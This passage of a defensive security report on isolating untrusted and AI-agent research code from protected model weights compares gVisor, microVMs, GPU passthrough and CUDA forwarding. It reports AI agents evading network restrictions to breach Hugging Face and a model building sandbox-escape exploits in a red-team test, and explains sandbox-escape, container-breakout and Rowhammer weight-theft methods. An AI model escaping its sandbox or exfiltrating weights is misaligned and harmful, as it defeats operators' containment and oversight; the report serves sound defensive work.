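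The failures clustered in a few software projects, so a single fix could sometimes repair hundreds of tasks. The causes included system calls that gVisor lacked or handled slightly differently. One difference made a common terminal program use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. Other failures came from tests that depended on exact timing.

Tencent's engineers tested coding tasks in more than ten programming languages and with many build tools, which is close to what an AI agent does when it prepares an experiment. Compatibility therefore looks like a weak reason not to sandbox this kind of code, provided someone can fix the 1–2% that breaks at first. However, the tasks were CPU-only and did not include training jobs, and the engineers published the results on the blog of the software they had chosen.

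### Escapes and host flaws in 2026

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2026, describes a test in which one of the firm's researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a QEMU virtual machine on a Linux computer. The model first built an exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in the host kernel, but the exploit crashed the machine instead of letting the model escape. After the researcher updated the kernel, the model got out through libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines network access. The host ran Debian 12, which still shipped a copy of libslirp with flaws that the library's developers had already fixed.

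The researcher then rebuilt QEMU and libslirp from the latest source code. In about 12 hours, the model found a new way out that combined four flaws in QEMU, KVM and libslirp, three of which were zero-days. The test was easier than a real escape in one respect, because the model started on the host with a login to the virtual machine and could probably learn more about the host than code confined to the guest could. Kata doesn't normally use libslirp, but it relies on the other two components when it runs on QEMU.

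The same model crashed the Firecracker host through Linux flaws that developers had already fixed in newer versions, but it didn't escape. The researcher thought it might have escaped with more time.

Researchers escaped from Firecracker that autumn. Vercel, a cloud company that runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs, had offered $1 million in prizes for breaking its sandbox. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo reports finding a flaw within three days. The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, and the attack worked without any failure in Firecracker or KVM. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning while researchers directed it and checked its findings, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026).

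On Vercel's live service, each packet that left the sandbox could reveal about 32 bytes of the host's memory. Yibelo demonstrated full control of a host only on test machines. A November follow-up, *Firecracker VM Escape*, explains how the same flaw led to root access on a Firecracker host. The Hacker News found no reports of real attacks.

Encryption keys are often 32 bytes long, so a host that held the key to encrypted weights could leak it in a single packet. Copying 500 GB of plaintext weights at 32 bytes per packet would take about 16 billion packets, or a little over four hours at a million packets per second, if the attacker could choose which memory to read and nobody noticed the traffic.

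An attacker may not need to escape the virtual machine to send data out. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, describes a flaw in Vercel's network filter that could let an agent send data to destinations its operator had not approved, although the virtual machine itself was not breached. Yibelo also recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents got around the network restrictions of their test environments and then breached systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When Vercel announced its challenge, it said that isolation depends on both the microVM and the host's network controls.

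None of these attacks broke out of gVisor, but this is only weak evidence in its favour because both the Trail of Bits test and Vercel's challenge targeted virtual machines. A somewhat better argument is that gVisor's developers continuously fuzz the sentry, feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs to find bugs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no continuous public fuzzing of the monitor in any microVM product they sampled.

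Slow updates make these risks worse. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the self-hosted version of E2B had kept the same default copy of Firecracker for 399 days. In the Trail of Bits test, two of the three attempts used only flaws that were already public or fixed somewhere. Operators can address such flaws by updating quickly, but this doesn't protect them against zero-days.

### What one unknown exploit gets an attacker

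Suppose an attacker already controls the Python code in a sandbox and, in a virtual machine, the guest kernel too. The number of further flaws needed to take over the host depends on the design:

| Design | Main code the attacker can reach next | Further flaws needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary container | Host kernel | One |
| gVisor | Sentry | Usually two: one in the sentry, one in the host kernel |
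| Firecracker | Monitor, KVM, host networking | Two through the monitor; one through KVM or host networking |
| Kata with QEMU | QEMU, file server, KVM, host networking | One or two, depending on how well the operator confines QEMU and the file server |

gVisor and Firecracker will both probably stop an exploit for a random part of Linux. But a state attacker with years to prepare can find out which sandbox a lab uses and look for a flaw in the layer it has to break. A small team using a commercially available AI model found PwnEscape in three days. A state may also hold several zero-days at once, so even a design that takes two flaws to break may only delay it.

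If gVisor ran inside a microVM, an attacker would have to break the sentry and probably the guest kernel before attacking KVM or the host's networking code, so a flaw like PwnEscape would no longer be enough on its own. gVisor's default mode doesn't need virtualization hardware and works well inside a virtual machine. But both layers would still share the host's kernel and processor, so they don't count as fully independent in RAND's sense.

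Sandboxes can also make attacks easier to notice. The Trail of Bits model crashed the host more than once while developing its exploits, and a failed PwnEscape attempt could also crash it. A lab that investigated every unexplained crash on its sandbox machines would have a chance of catching an attacker early. Machines in large clusters often crash for ordinary reasons, so this only works if the sandbox machines are few or reliable enough for someone to check each crash.

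If a sandbox runs on a machine that holds plaintext weights in memory, an attacker who takes over the host can normally get the weights. Against a state, the sandbox is therefore worth having as an extra obstacle but shouldn't be the main boundary. Sharing a processor can also leak data through side channels such as Spectre. According to its documentation, gVisor generally doesn't protect against these, and virtual machines don't reliably prevent them either.

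Putting the Python code on a separate physical host avoids most of these problems. An attacker who escapes the sandbox then controls a machine with no weights on it. To reach the weights, the attacker has to exploit a flaw over the network, either in the weight process's interface or in the software that receives its network traffic. PwnEscape wouldn't have worked from a separate host, because it requires running code in a virtual machine on the host under attack. The separation also removes processor side channels that depend on shared hardware.

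Running CPU-only code on a separate host adds little delay or expense. Sending a 16 MB batch over a 10-gigabit network link takes about 13 milliseconds, and CPU servers are cheap compared with the GPUs that do the training. A separate host is the better boundary whenever the code hasn't passed review, comes from an AI agent or handles outside data, as long as it exchanges only batches and small results with the weight process. Most orchestration code meets these conditions. A sandbox on the separate host is still useful because it keeps experiments from interfering with one another and adds another barrier for an attacker.

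The separation fails if the two machines share an administrator's password, writable storage, a management network or anything else an attacker can use. The sandbox host should have network access to the weight process's interface and as little else as possible, since the breach of Hugging Face started with agents that found a way around their network restrictions.

Code that sends thousands of small operations to a GPU in each training step is harder to move, because every operation that waits for a reply would also wait for the network.

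## Giving a sandboxed program access to a GPU

The obvious way to avoid that wait is to put a GPU in the machine that runs the research code. A researcher or an AI agent might use it to train a small model or test a new GPU kernel on random numbers, without the protected weights. But the program could use the GPU to take over the host, and from there reach another job's weights in host memory, on a local disk or on a neighbouring GPU.

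### How CUDA programs get past ordinary sandbox controls

PyTorch controls NVIDIA GPUs through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general-purpose computing on them. A CUDA program opens several device files and sends requests to the GPU driver through ioctls, which are system calls that take a command number and, usually, the address of a block of parameters whose layout depends on the command. *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the design document for gVisor's GPU support, lists the 24 kinds of ioctl that one minimal CUDA program used. One of them carries a second layer of commands, and the program used about 55 kinds of those, including nine that gVisor's developers couldn't find in the open-source version of the driver.

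A sandbox has to let these requests through or the GPU won't work. The code that handles them runs inside the operating-system kernel, and there is a lot of it. One Linux GPU driver has more than three million lines.

The security company Quarkslab found two flaws in NVIDIA's Linux driver that an unprivileged program could exploit. An ioctl for mapping memory followed a null pointer when the program gave it a kind of memory that belongs to no GPU. The kernel then killed the program's thread and freed the thread's stack, but the driver kept a pointer to the stack. Quarkslab's exploit filled the freed memory with its own data and went on to gain read and write access to kernel memory.

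The exploit ran on a laptop and used the webcam's buffers to fill the freed memory, so an attacker on a server would need another way to fill it. NVIDIA fixed both flaws in October 2025, but it publishes new driver flaws in batches every three or four months, according to gVisor. The May 2026 batch contained 14, the worst rated 8.8 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*.

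The program uses ioctls mostly for setup. Data and the commands that start work on the GPU pass through memory that the driver maps into the program's address space. Once this memory is mapped, the program can write to it without making a system call, so neither a seccomp filter nor gVisor's sentry intercepts these writes.

The GPU also reads and writes host memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). A program can ask the driver to lock part of its memory so that the GPU can use it. The driver has to check that this memory belongs to the program, because the processor's memory protections don't apply to the GPU's transfers. An IOMMU, hardware that limits which host memory a device may read or write, can stop a transfer to the wrong place. But when the driver runs on the host, it also helps set what the IOMMU allows.

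The cloud company Fly.io rented GPUs to customers who could run any code on them. In *We Were Wrong About GPUs*, the company calls a GPU "just about the worst case hardware peripheral" for these reasons.

### A container with the GPU exposed

The simplest method is to make the GPU's device files available inside an ordinary container. The program then uses the host's driver directly, and one driver flaw can be enough to take over the host. The term "GPU passthrough" can obscure this risk. It normally means assigning a physical device directly to a virtual machine, which provides much stronger isolation, but NVIDIA's *What is the best way to give a sandboxed agent GPU access* (2026) uses it to advertise the OpenShell sandbox, which exposes the device inside a container.

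Besides the device files, a container needs NVIDIA libraries that match the version of the host's driver. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds them to the container. It runs with high privileges on the host while the container is starting, when some of the container's restrictions are not yet in force. Researchers at the security company Wiz have twice found ways for a malicious container image (the files and settings from which a container starts) to exploit this.

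Wiz describes the earlier flaw, CVE-2024-0132, as a gap between checking a file and using it:

1. The toolkit looks in the image for certain CUDA library files and records their paths. In the malicious image it finds a directory and an ordinary file.
2. It mounts the directory at a destination inside the container. The attacker has made that destination a link back to the folder the toolkit has just searched, so the directory's contents now cover the folder.
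3. It moves on to the ordinary file. At that path there is now a link pointing to the root of the host's file system, and the toolkit mounts that instead.

The container can then read all of the host's files but can't write to them, which is enough to steal an unencrypted checkpoint. Wiz's researchers also used the host's Docker control socket, which still worked, to start a new container with full privileges. NVIDIA's first patch was incomplete, and version 1.17.4 of the toolkit fixed the rest. The flaw also affected gVisor, because the toolkit runs outside the sandbox. On some systems, the step through Docker's socket needed changes to work with gVisor.

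Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a simpler attack, which exploits CVE-2025-23266. One of the toolkit's start-up programs ran as a privileged process on the host but took its environment variables from the container image. The variable `LD_PRELOAD` makes a program load whatever library it names. A three-line image definition could therefore supply a malicious library, set `LD_PRELOAD` to load it, and run code as root on the host. NVIDIA published a fix in July 2025.

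Both attacks require control of the container image. Starting every sandbox from a fixed, reviewed image would make them much harder, because an attacker who controls only a Python script inside the sandbox can't choose the files and settings the toolkit reads at start-up. But AI agents often build their own images, and an agent allowed to do so could have exploited either flaw. After both discoveries, Wiz advised operators to add at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization, rather than rely on containers alone.

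### gVisor's nvproxy

gVisor handles GPU requests with a component of the sentry called nvproxy. The program sees what look like NVIDIA's device files, but the sentry provides them. Based on the gVisor design document, a request goes through these steps:

1. The program makes an ioctl, and the sentry intercepts it as it does any other system call.
2. The sentry looks up the command. If nobody has implemented it in nvproxy, the request fails.
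3. The sentry copies the parameters into its own memory, along with any further data they point to.
4. It makes the same ioctl to the host's driver, with addresses in its own memory in place of the program's.
5. It copies the results back to the program.

The sentry sets up GPU memory mappings but doesn't handle or inspect the traffic that passes through them. Perot (2023), in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*, says that most traffic to and from the GPU goes through shared memory, where gVisor adds no overhead.

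The copying in step 3 also limits which driver commands a sandboxed program can use. The sentry can copy parameters only if it knows their layout, so a developer has to write support for each command individually. Rarely used parts of the driver, where bugs may go unnoticed for longest, should therefore mostly be unreachable. NVIDIA doesn't promise to keep the layouts stable, so gVisor's *package nvproxy* keeps a separate list of supported requests for each driver version.

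But the requests that nvproxy passes on reach the real driver mostly unchanged. The mapping ioctl in Quarkslab's exploit is one of the 24 that the minimal CUDA program needed, so nvproxy can't simply block it. It could still stop the exploit by refusing to create the unusual kind of memory that triggers the crash. That kind wasn't on the 2023 list, but gVisor's developers have added many requests since. They wrote in 2023 that NVIDIA reveals too little about its flaws for them to tell how many of those flaws this filtering would protect against.

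The list of permitted requests has also had gaps. In *nvproxy*, a change to gVisor proposed in April 2026, ibondarenko1 counted 183 second-layer commands with their own handlers. Two other groups of commands had none, and the sentry forwarded up to 1 MB of unchecked data to the driver for each. The change would reject both groups. A gVisor maintainer agreed with the aim but pointed out that an older version of NVIDIA's software had still used some of these commands. Because NVIDIA doesn't document them, gVisor's developers can't write proper checks for them. They must either block the commands, which may break some programs, or let unknown data through.

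The seccomp filter that limits the sentry's own calls to the host is also weaker for GPUs. It can read an ioctl's command number but not parameters held in memory, and the second-layer command is one of those parameters. If the filter allows the ioctl that carries these commands, an attacker who controls the sentry can send any of them, including ones nvproxy would refuse.

The design document lists further isolation between GPU workloads as a non-goal. gVisor relies on NVIDIA's driver, which normally stops one program from using another's GPU objects. On gVisor's mailing list, Ge asked whether gVisor prevents arbitrary DMA on machines without an IOMMU, and Liu, a gVisor developer, replied that gVisor adds no hardware isolation beyond what NVIDIA's driver configures (Liu and Ge, 2023).

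Google Cloud, which sells gVisor as part of GKE Sandbox, tells customers that GKE Sandbox "doesn't mitigate all NVIDIA driver vulnerabilities" but still protects against flaws in the rest of the Linux kernel. It also warns them not to let sandboxes take turns on one GPU, because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them from one another. gVisor's nvproxy is clearly better than a plain container, but it adds little against a state attacker who knows of a flaw in one of the permitted driver requests.

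GKE Sandbox also doesn't support RDMA, which lets GPUs in different servers exchange data without going through the main processors. The 16 GPUs in the running example would typically sit in two servers of eight, so training across them would be slow. Experiments that fit in one server wouldn't be affected.

### Passthrough to a virtual machine

Passthrough takes the host's NVIDIA driver out of the path altogether:

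1. The operator detaches the GPU from the host's NVIDIA driver and attaches it to vfio-pci, a small general-purpose driver that hands devices to virtual machines. According to Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough*, no process on the host may have the GPU open during the switch.
2. The virtual machine monitor makes the GPU's registers and memory appear inside the guest.
3. The guest loads its own copy of NVIDIA's driver and controls the hardware itself.
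4. The host sets up the IOMMU so that the GPU can reach only the guest's part of host memory.

A flaw like Quarkslab's then gives an attacker control of only the guest's kernel. To reach the host, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the monitor, KVM or host networking code that any virtual machine exposes, or in the parts that passthrough adds. These include the code that presents the GPU to the guest, the vfio-pci driver, the IOMMU's configuration and the GPU itself. This is a real gain against a state with a stock of driver zero-days, but PwnEscape, which attacked the host's networking code, would work just as well against a virtual machine with a GPU.

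The IOMMU can only check transfers that pass through it. Servers with many GPUs usually connect them through PCIe switches, which may let two devices exchange data without involving the IOMMU. Linux therefore puts devices that it can't separate into the same IOMMU group, and an operator has to give the whole group to one virtual machine. In OpenStack's *outstanding issues with GPU passthrough*, a 2018 discussion among people who run private clouds, one participant worried that a compromised device might get around the IOMMU by abusing Address Translation Services, which lets a device keep its own copies of address translations. The same participant believed that the largest cloud providers take care to turn this feature off.

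#### Reset and firmware

A GPU usually goes to another job after a virtual machine shuts down. If the earlier job left weights in the GPU's memory, the next program could read them. In the running example, each GPU would expose a sixteenth of the model. Linux may try to reset a device when a virtual machine releases it, but a reset doesn't necessarily erase memory. The operator has to make sure the GPU has been reset and its memory erased before assigning it again.

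A compromise of a GPU's firmware can survive even a complete reset, because some of the firmware is stored permanently on the card. The firmware runs on the GPU's own processors, and a guest with passthrough can send commands to them directly. *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io* (Braun, 2025) includes firmware among the attack surfaces that the company had to consider. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so an attacker would need a flaw in the signature check or in the signed firmware itself. Finding and exploiting such a flaw is difficult, but a state could spend years trying.

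If a sandboxed program altered a GPU's firmware, and the lab later assigned that GPU to the weight process, the GPU could copy weights from inside the boundary. The safest policy is never to move a GPU from untrusted work to protected weights. This reduces flexibility somewhat, because labs like to shift GPUs between jobs as demand changes. A lab that has to move them could first check the firmware using attestation, a signed hardware statement of what code a machine is running. But attestation depends on the same hardware that the attacker may have compromised.

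#### NVLink

NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, carries data from one GPU's memory to another's without using PCIe, so the IOMMU doesn't check these transfers. In a typical eight-GPU server, switch chips connect all the GPUs. This isn't a problem if a single virtual machine has all eight. If two virtual machines share the server, only the switch configuration keeps one from reaching the other's GPU memory. The program that configures the switches is therefore part of the trusted computing base and has to run where neither virtual machine can change it.

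Not sharing the server is simpler. Fly.io ran its GPU customers on machines that had no other workloads, and accepted that these machines would be partly idle. It also paid two outside firms for large security assessments. For a lab, using dedicated GPU machines is the equivalent of putting CPU-only code on a separate host.

*GPU Security*, an assessment by Golem, which runs a marketplace for computing power, concludes that none of the sharing methods it examined provides guarantees. It recommends passthrough with a trusted, regularly updated kernel and driver in the guest, plus further isolation inside the guest. gVisor with nvproxy could supply that inner layer. It already does so in effect on Google's cloud, because Google passes GPUs through to its virtual machines. There, the "host" driver that receives nvproxy's requests runs inside a virtual machine, so a driver flaw exposes that machine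 before it exposes the physical server.

### GPU support in Kata and Firecracker

Kata supports GPU passthrough, but not with every monitor. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes Kubernetes software that attaches all of a machine's GPUs to vfio-pci and makes them available to Kata virtual machines. These configurations normally use QEMU. Google's Kata service uses the smaller Cloud Hypervisor and doesn't support GPUs. A lab that wants GPUs in Kata will therefore probably use QEMU, the large monitor in which an AI model found new flaws during the Trail of Bits test.

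The limit comes from Google's service, since Cloud Hypervisor itself can pass GPUs through. Fly.io, which used Firecracker for everything else, chose Cloud Hypervisor for this reason. Phoronix's *Cloud Hypervisor 38 Brings Extended CPU Affinity, Improved VFIO Device Support* reports that since version 38 it has also allowed direct transfers between GPUs in the same virtual machine, which helps with work that spans several GPUs. Fly.io got whole GPUs working but failed to divide them between customers. Its engineers spent months trying to make NVIDIA's host drivers work with Cloud Hypervisor for this, at one point editing the driver files so that the drivers would treat it as QEMU.

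Firecracker had no released support for GPU passthrough as of June 2026. Version 1.13.0, released in 2025, added optional support for PCI, the standard that GPUs use to connect to a computer. In April 2026, ShadowCurse (2026) proposed a change that would let Firecracker pass through PCI devices such as GPUs, network adapters and storage drives. The change was still open in June, and its automated tests used a storage drive.

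The proposal would also give up some of Firecracker's advantages, making a microVM with a GPU behave more like an ordinary virtual machine. A virtual machine with a passed-through device couldn't use snapshots, which operators rely on to start sandboxes quickly from a saved state, because Firecracker can't save the device's internal state. An earlier Firecracker prototype also had to reserve all of the guest's memory at start-up, since a GPU may use any part of it at any time.

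Docker Sandboxes, the product with the file-server flaw from September 2026, also supports GPU passthrough. The feature is experimental and requires a GPU that nothing else on the host is using, according to Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough*.

### Forwarding CUDA calls to another process

With CUDA call forwarding, the sandboxed program has no access to the GPU's device files. Instead, it gets a substitute for NVIDIA's CUDA library with the same functions. When PyTorch calls one of them, the substitute sends the function's name and arguments to a server process outside the sandbox. The server calls the real CUDA library, which sends ioctls to the driver, and then the server sends back the result. rCUDA, a research system from around 2010, worked this way to let many computers share a few GPUs over a network.

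Chrome's GPU process works in a similar way. A forwarding server improves security by limiting what an attacker can send to the driver. Quarkslab's exploit bypassed NVIDIA's libraries and built its own ioctls. With a forwarding server, an attacker can only request CUDA functions, and NVIDIA's library turns those requests into ioctls. This should block many unusual combinations of driver requests, although a permitted series of CUDA calls could still trigger a driver bug.

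The server becomes the attacker's next target. NVIDIA's library normally runs in the same process as the program that calls it, so its developers had little reason to treat the caller as hostile. The server therefore has to check every size and address before passing it to the library. It may also have to run a complicated compiler on GPU kernels that the attacker wrote. An attacker who takes over the server can make ioctls directly, like a program in an ordinary container. Each sandbox also needs its own server process, because if several sandboxes shared one, their GPU kernels would normally run in the same GPU address space and could read one another's data.

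Forwarding works across a network, so the sandbox and the GPU can be on different machines. Most calls only start work on the GPU, and the program can continue without waiting for a reply. The substitute library can therefore send these calls in batches and wait only when the program reads a value, such as the loss, which keeps the delay manageable. If the program instead waited 50 microseconds for a reply to each of 10,000 calls in a training step, the waiting would add half a second.

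Upkeep is harder because CUDA has hundreds of functions, NVIDIA changes them regularly, and its own math libraries use undocumented ones. Features that let the GPU and the program share host memory are also hard to support when the two are on separate machines. A lab could support only the functions its researchers use, which would also reduce the attack surface, but someone would have to add more whenever an experiment needed them.

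### Which methods keep the host's driver out of reach

For untrusted code that needs its own GPU, passthrough to a virtual machine on a dedicated server is the strongest option available today without custom engineering. gVisor is worth adding inside the virtual machine if the program works with it.

| Method | Where the NVIDIA driver runs | What the program can attack next | What it shares with other jobs on the machine | Host driver out of reach? |
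| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Container with the GPU exposed | Host kernel | Host driver, host kernel; the toolkit, through a malicious image | Host kernel and driver | No |
| gVisor with nvproxy | Host kernel | Sentry; host driver, through permitted requests; the toolkit, through a malicious image | Host kernel and driver | No, but fewer requests reach it |
| Passthrough to a virtual machine | Guest kernel | Monitor, KVM, host networking, vfio-pci, GPU firmware | Host kernel, and possibly PCIe and NVLink switches | Yes |
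| CUDA forwarding, same machine | Host kernel | Forwarding server and CUDA library, then the host driver | Host kernel and driver | Only while the server holds and no permitted call triggers a driver bug |
| CUDA forwarding, separate GPU machine | GPU machine's kernel | Forwarding server and CUDA library, then that machine's driver | On the GPU machine, its kernel and driver | Yes for the sandbox's host; for the GPU machine, as in the row above |

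All these methods protect the host and other jobs from the program, but none stops it from reading weights already on a GPU assigned to it. With the first three, a single CUDA call copies those weights into the program's memory. A forwarding server could block that call, but the program could still send a GPU kernel that copies the weights into an output the program is allowed to receive.

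## Whether a researcher's GPU kernel can read weights in GPU memory

Researchers write their own GPU kernels to try new forms of attention or number formats, and to speed up existing steps. Most use CUDA C++ or Triton, a Python-based language that compiles to GPU code. Whether such a kernel can read the weights depends mainly on its GPU context, which is like a process on a CPU and has its own address space. A kernel in the same context as the weights can read them without exploiting any flaw. The page tables set up by the GPU driver should stop a kernel in a different context, but security researchers broke this protection on some GPUs in 2026.

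### GPU contexts and page tables

A program gets a context when it first calls CUDA, and its kernels use virtual addresses specific to that context. The GPU translates these addresses to physical ones using the context's page tables. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes this translation on NVIDIA GPUs. Each table entry covers a page of 4 KB, 64 KB or 2 MB. It holds the page's physical address, a read-only flag and a field showing whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the host's. A kernel can't reach a physical page that has no entry in its context's tables.

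Only the driver and a few privileged components on the GPU should be able to change these tables. The tables are stored in the same GPU memory chips as the weights.

Page tables separate one GPU context from another, but all kernels in the same context use the same tables, so the tables don't isolate tensors within a context.

### A kernel that receives only activations

Suppose a researcher wants to test a new activation function inside the protected model. The researcher's kernel has to read one tensor of activations, the intermediate values that a model computes from its input, and write another. The weight process launches the kernel in its own context and passes it two pointers and a length, but no pointer to any weight.

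In CUDA, a pointer is a number, so a researcher's kernel can add any offset to it and load whatever is at the resulting address. If the activations take up virtual addresses from 8 GiB to 16 GiB and the weights start at 16 GiB, a kernel that loads from 16 GiB plus 4,096 bytes gets a piece of the weights. The page tables allow the load because the model's own kernels need the same page. The kernel can then copy the values to its output tensor, which it is allowed to write to.

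The attacker doesn't need to know the memory layout in advance. PyTorch reserves memory in large contiguous blocks, as Jain and colleagues point out, so addresses close to a valid pointer usually hold other tensors. Guessing at random is risky because a load from an address with no page-table entry crashes the whole context, though a crash would look like an ordinary bug.

Kernels sometimes read outside their tensors by accident, too. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid et al., 2026) describes one that loads numbers eight at a time without checking the tensor's length. If the tensor has only one element, the kernel also reads the next seven numbers in memory and uses them in its computation. Most checking tools miss this when the tensor and the one after it are in the same large allocation, because they only check whether the address is inside the allocation.

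### Running the kernel in a separate context

A lab could run the researcher's kernel in a separate process, and so in a separate context, and share only the activations with it. CUDA can make a block of GPU memory visible to two processes. It shares the whole underlying block, so the activations would need blocks that contain no weights. The two contexts then have to share the GPU in one of the ways that Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues (2024), in *Guardian*, compare:

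| Method | Address spaces | Effect of an illegal memory access | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several streams of work in one context | Shared | May succeed | No protection |
| Time-slicing | Separate | Stops only the offending job | One job runs at a time, and switching takes time |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Separate | Can stop every job on the GPU | Jobs have to trust one another not to crash |
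| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Separate, with separate hardware | Stops only the offending job | Fixed partition sizes |

With time-slicing, the GPU runs one context for a while, saves its state, discards its cached address translations and loads the next context. A custom activation function might run 200 times in a training step, which would take 400 switches. At one millisecond each, they would add 0.4 seconds to the step.

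MPS avoids these switches by running kernels from several processes at once, giving each process its own address translations, but the processes still share some scheduling and storage resources. When Pavlidakis and colleagues made one process access an illegal address, the MPS server and all the other processes stopped. A bug in an experimental kernel could therefore end a training run.

MIG divides the GPU's memory and cores between partitions in hardware, so it isolates jobs best. It doesn't suit large models, though. On an 80 GB H100, the largest partition short of the whole GPU has 40 GB, and each GPU in the running example holds 62.5 GB of weights. Changing the partitions also requires a reset.

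### GPUBreach and other Rowhammer attacks

Time-slicing and MPS both depend on correct page tables. Rapidly accessing one row of memory cells can make electrical charge leak from nearby rows until some of their bits flip. A Rowhammer attack uses this effect and can change memory that the attacker has no permission to write. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips on a discrete GPU. They flipped eight bits across four memory banks of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, and used flips of this kind to reduce the accuracy of machine learning models by up to 80%.

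GPUBreach used Rowhammer to corrupt page tables. An ordinary CUDA program with no special rights gained read and write access to all of the GPU's memory, including memory that belonged to other processes. Lin and colleagues used this access in several ways:

- They copied the weights of language models with about seven billion parameters from a running inference server. Each model took up about 16 GB, and copying it took about a minute and a half.
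- They recovered a secret key from a cryptography library in 44 of 1,000 attempts.
- They changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's matrix library, which reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80% to about 0.1%.
- They took over the host and opened a root shell with the IOMMU turned on.

At the same speed, copying 62.5 GB from one GPU would take about six minutes. The researchers used the stolen weights only to identify a model's family and didn't try to rebuild a working copy. Rebuilding one is probably not a major obstacle, since Jain and colleagues reconstructed up to 11 GB of a model from raw dumps of GPU memory in about eight hours.

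The IOMMU didn't protect the host because it has to let the GPU write to buffers that the GPU shares with its driver. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver uses values from these buffers without checking them. If the GPU is passed through to a virtual machine, an attack through these buffers should reach only the guest's kernel, but the weights on the GPU would still be exposed.

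The attack worked on one GPU model, the RTX A6000, with GDDR6 memory and error correction turned off. The researchers found two cloud providers that rented out these cards with error correction off by default, probably because it slows the card by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory. MPS doesn't stop the attack, and nobody has tested it with MIG or NVIDIA's confidential computing. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two other attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also reached root through GPU page tables, but with the IOMMU off.

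GPUThor removed one of these conditions. Error correction on these cards can repair one flipped bit in every 16 bytes and detect two, but three can get past it. On an A6000, GPUThor caused about 150 times as many flips per gigabyte as the strongest earlier attack. With error correction and the IOMMU both on, Lin and colleagues still became root on a machine with an A6000, in less than two minutes after four days of preparation on that card. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports this result for four models of card, but the GPUThor paper demonstrates it only on the A6000. The researchers rented the other three, and the provider didn't let them turn error correction on.

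NVIDIA issued a security notice in August 2026. According to OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), written for research computing centres, the notice advises using error correction and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and choosing data-centre products where security matters more. Monitoring could catch a careless attacker, since hammering causes many small errors that the GPU corrects and counts. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter mostly stops rising after a few thousand errors.

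Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use a different kind of memory, HBM. The GPUThor researchers saw no flips on the A30, the one HBM card they tested, or on several newer cards with other memory. This is fairly good news for labs, but the GPUBreach paper reports that NVIDIA's notice lists the H100's generation among those that Rowhammer may affect. HBM isn't immune in principle either. In a laboratory test of a related effect, *ColumnDisturb* (2025) found that disturbing four HBM2 chips caused 1.6 to 2.4 times as many flips as leaving them idle. The test was far from a realistic attack, because the chips went one to four seconds without the refresh that normally restores each cell's charge every few hundredths of a second.

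A state could test many more HBM chips than academics can rent, and could keep its findings secret. Running honest researchers' kernels in a separate context is worthwhile because it prevents accidental reads. But relying on page tables as the main protection against a state would be unwise when the weights are on the same GPU.

### Adding bounds checks to the kernel

If the kernel has to share a context with the weights, the weight process can modify the kernel's code before running it. Guardian modifies the kernel's PTX, an assembly-like language that NVIDIA's compiler and Triton produce on the way to machine code. It also forwards CUDA calls, so programs can't run an unmodified kernel.

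Guardian gives each program one contiguous partition of GPU memory. The partition's size is a power of two, and its starting address is a multiple of that size. Guardian inserts two bitwise instructions before each load and store. The first keeps only the low bits of the address, which give a position within the partition. The second adds the partition's starting address.

In the earlier example, the partition is 8 GiB long and starts at 8 GiB. The kernel again tries to load from 16 GiB plus 4,096 bytes. The first instruction reduces the address to 4,096, and the second changes it to 8 GiB plus 4,096, which is among the activations. The kernel gets one of its own values instead of a weight. Every possible address ends up inside the partition, however the kernel computed it.

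Pavlidakis and colleagues measured an average overhead of 9%, with a range of 4–12%, on workloads in PyTorch and the older machine learning framework Caffe. In a weight process, only the untrusted kernels need these checks. If those kernels take up a tenth of a training step, slowing them by 9% adds less than 1% to the whole step.

Guardian covers the main kinds of GPU memory but leaves others for future work, including unified memory, which the CPU and GPU share. Newer GPUs such as the H100 have instructions that copy a whole block of memory at once. Checking only the starting address isn't enough for these instructions, so a lab would have to extend Guardian's design or ban the instructions.

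Even with perfect checks, the activation partition may contain weights. The communication library puts weight slices from other GPUs into temporary buffers. PyTorch may later reuse the same memory for activations without clearing it, so a kernel could read the leftover weights.

Activations also reveal weights indirectly. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix, Y = WX. If a kernel can read both X and Y, and X includes enough linearly independent inputs, the kernel can solve for W. A matrix that takes 16,384 numbers per token requires 16,384 linearly independent inputs, and a training batch of four million tokens supplies far more inputs than that. Rounding would make the solution approximate, but extra tokens would reduce the error. PyTorch keeps many activations for the backward pass, so both X and Y may well be in the partition.

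The weight process can avoid most of this by giving the kernel its own small partition, clearing it, and copying in only the tensor the kernel needs. But bounds checks restrict virtual addresses, so they wouldn't stop a Rowhammer attack that changed which physical memory those addresses refer to.

Browsers take a similar approach with WebGPU, the standard that lets web pages use the GPU. Pages must write their GPU programs, called shaders, in a restricted language. A shader can't turn a number into a pointer and can only index buffers that the page has attached to it. The browser's compiler adds code to keep each index within its buffer. The browser also clears new buffers so that shaders can't read leftover data. This protects each buffer separately, whereas Guardian protects a whole partition.

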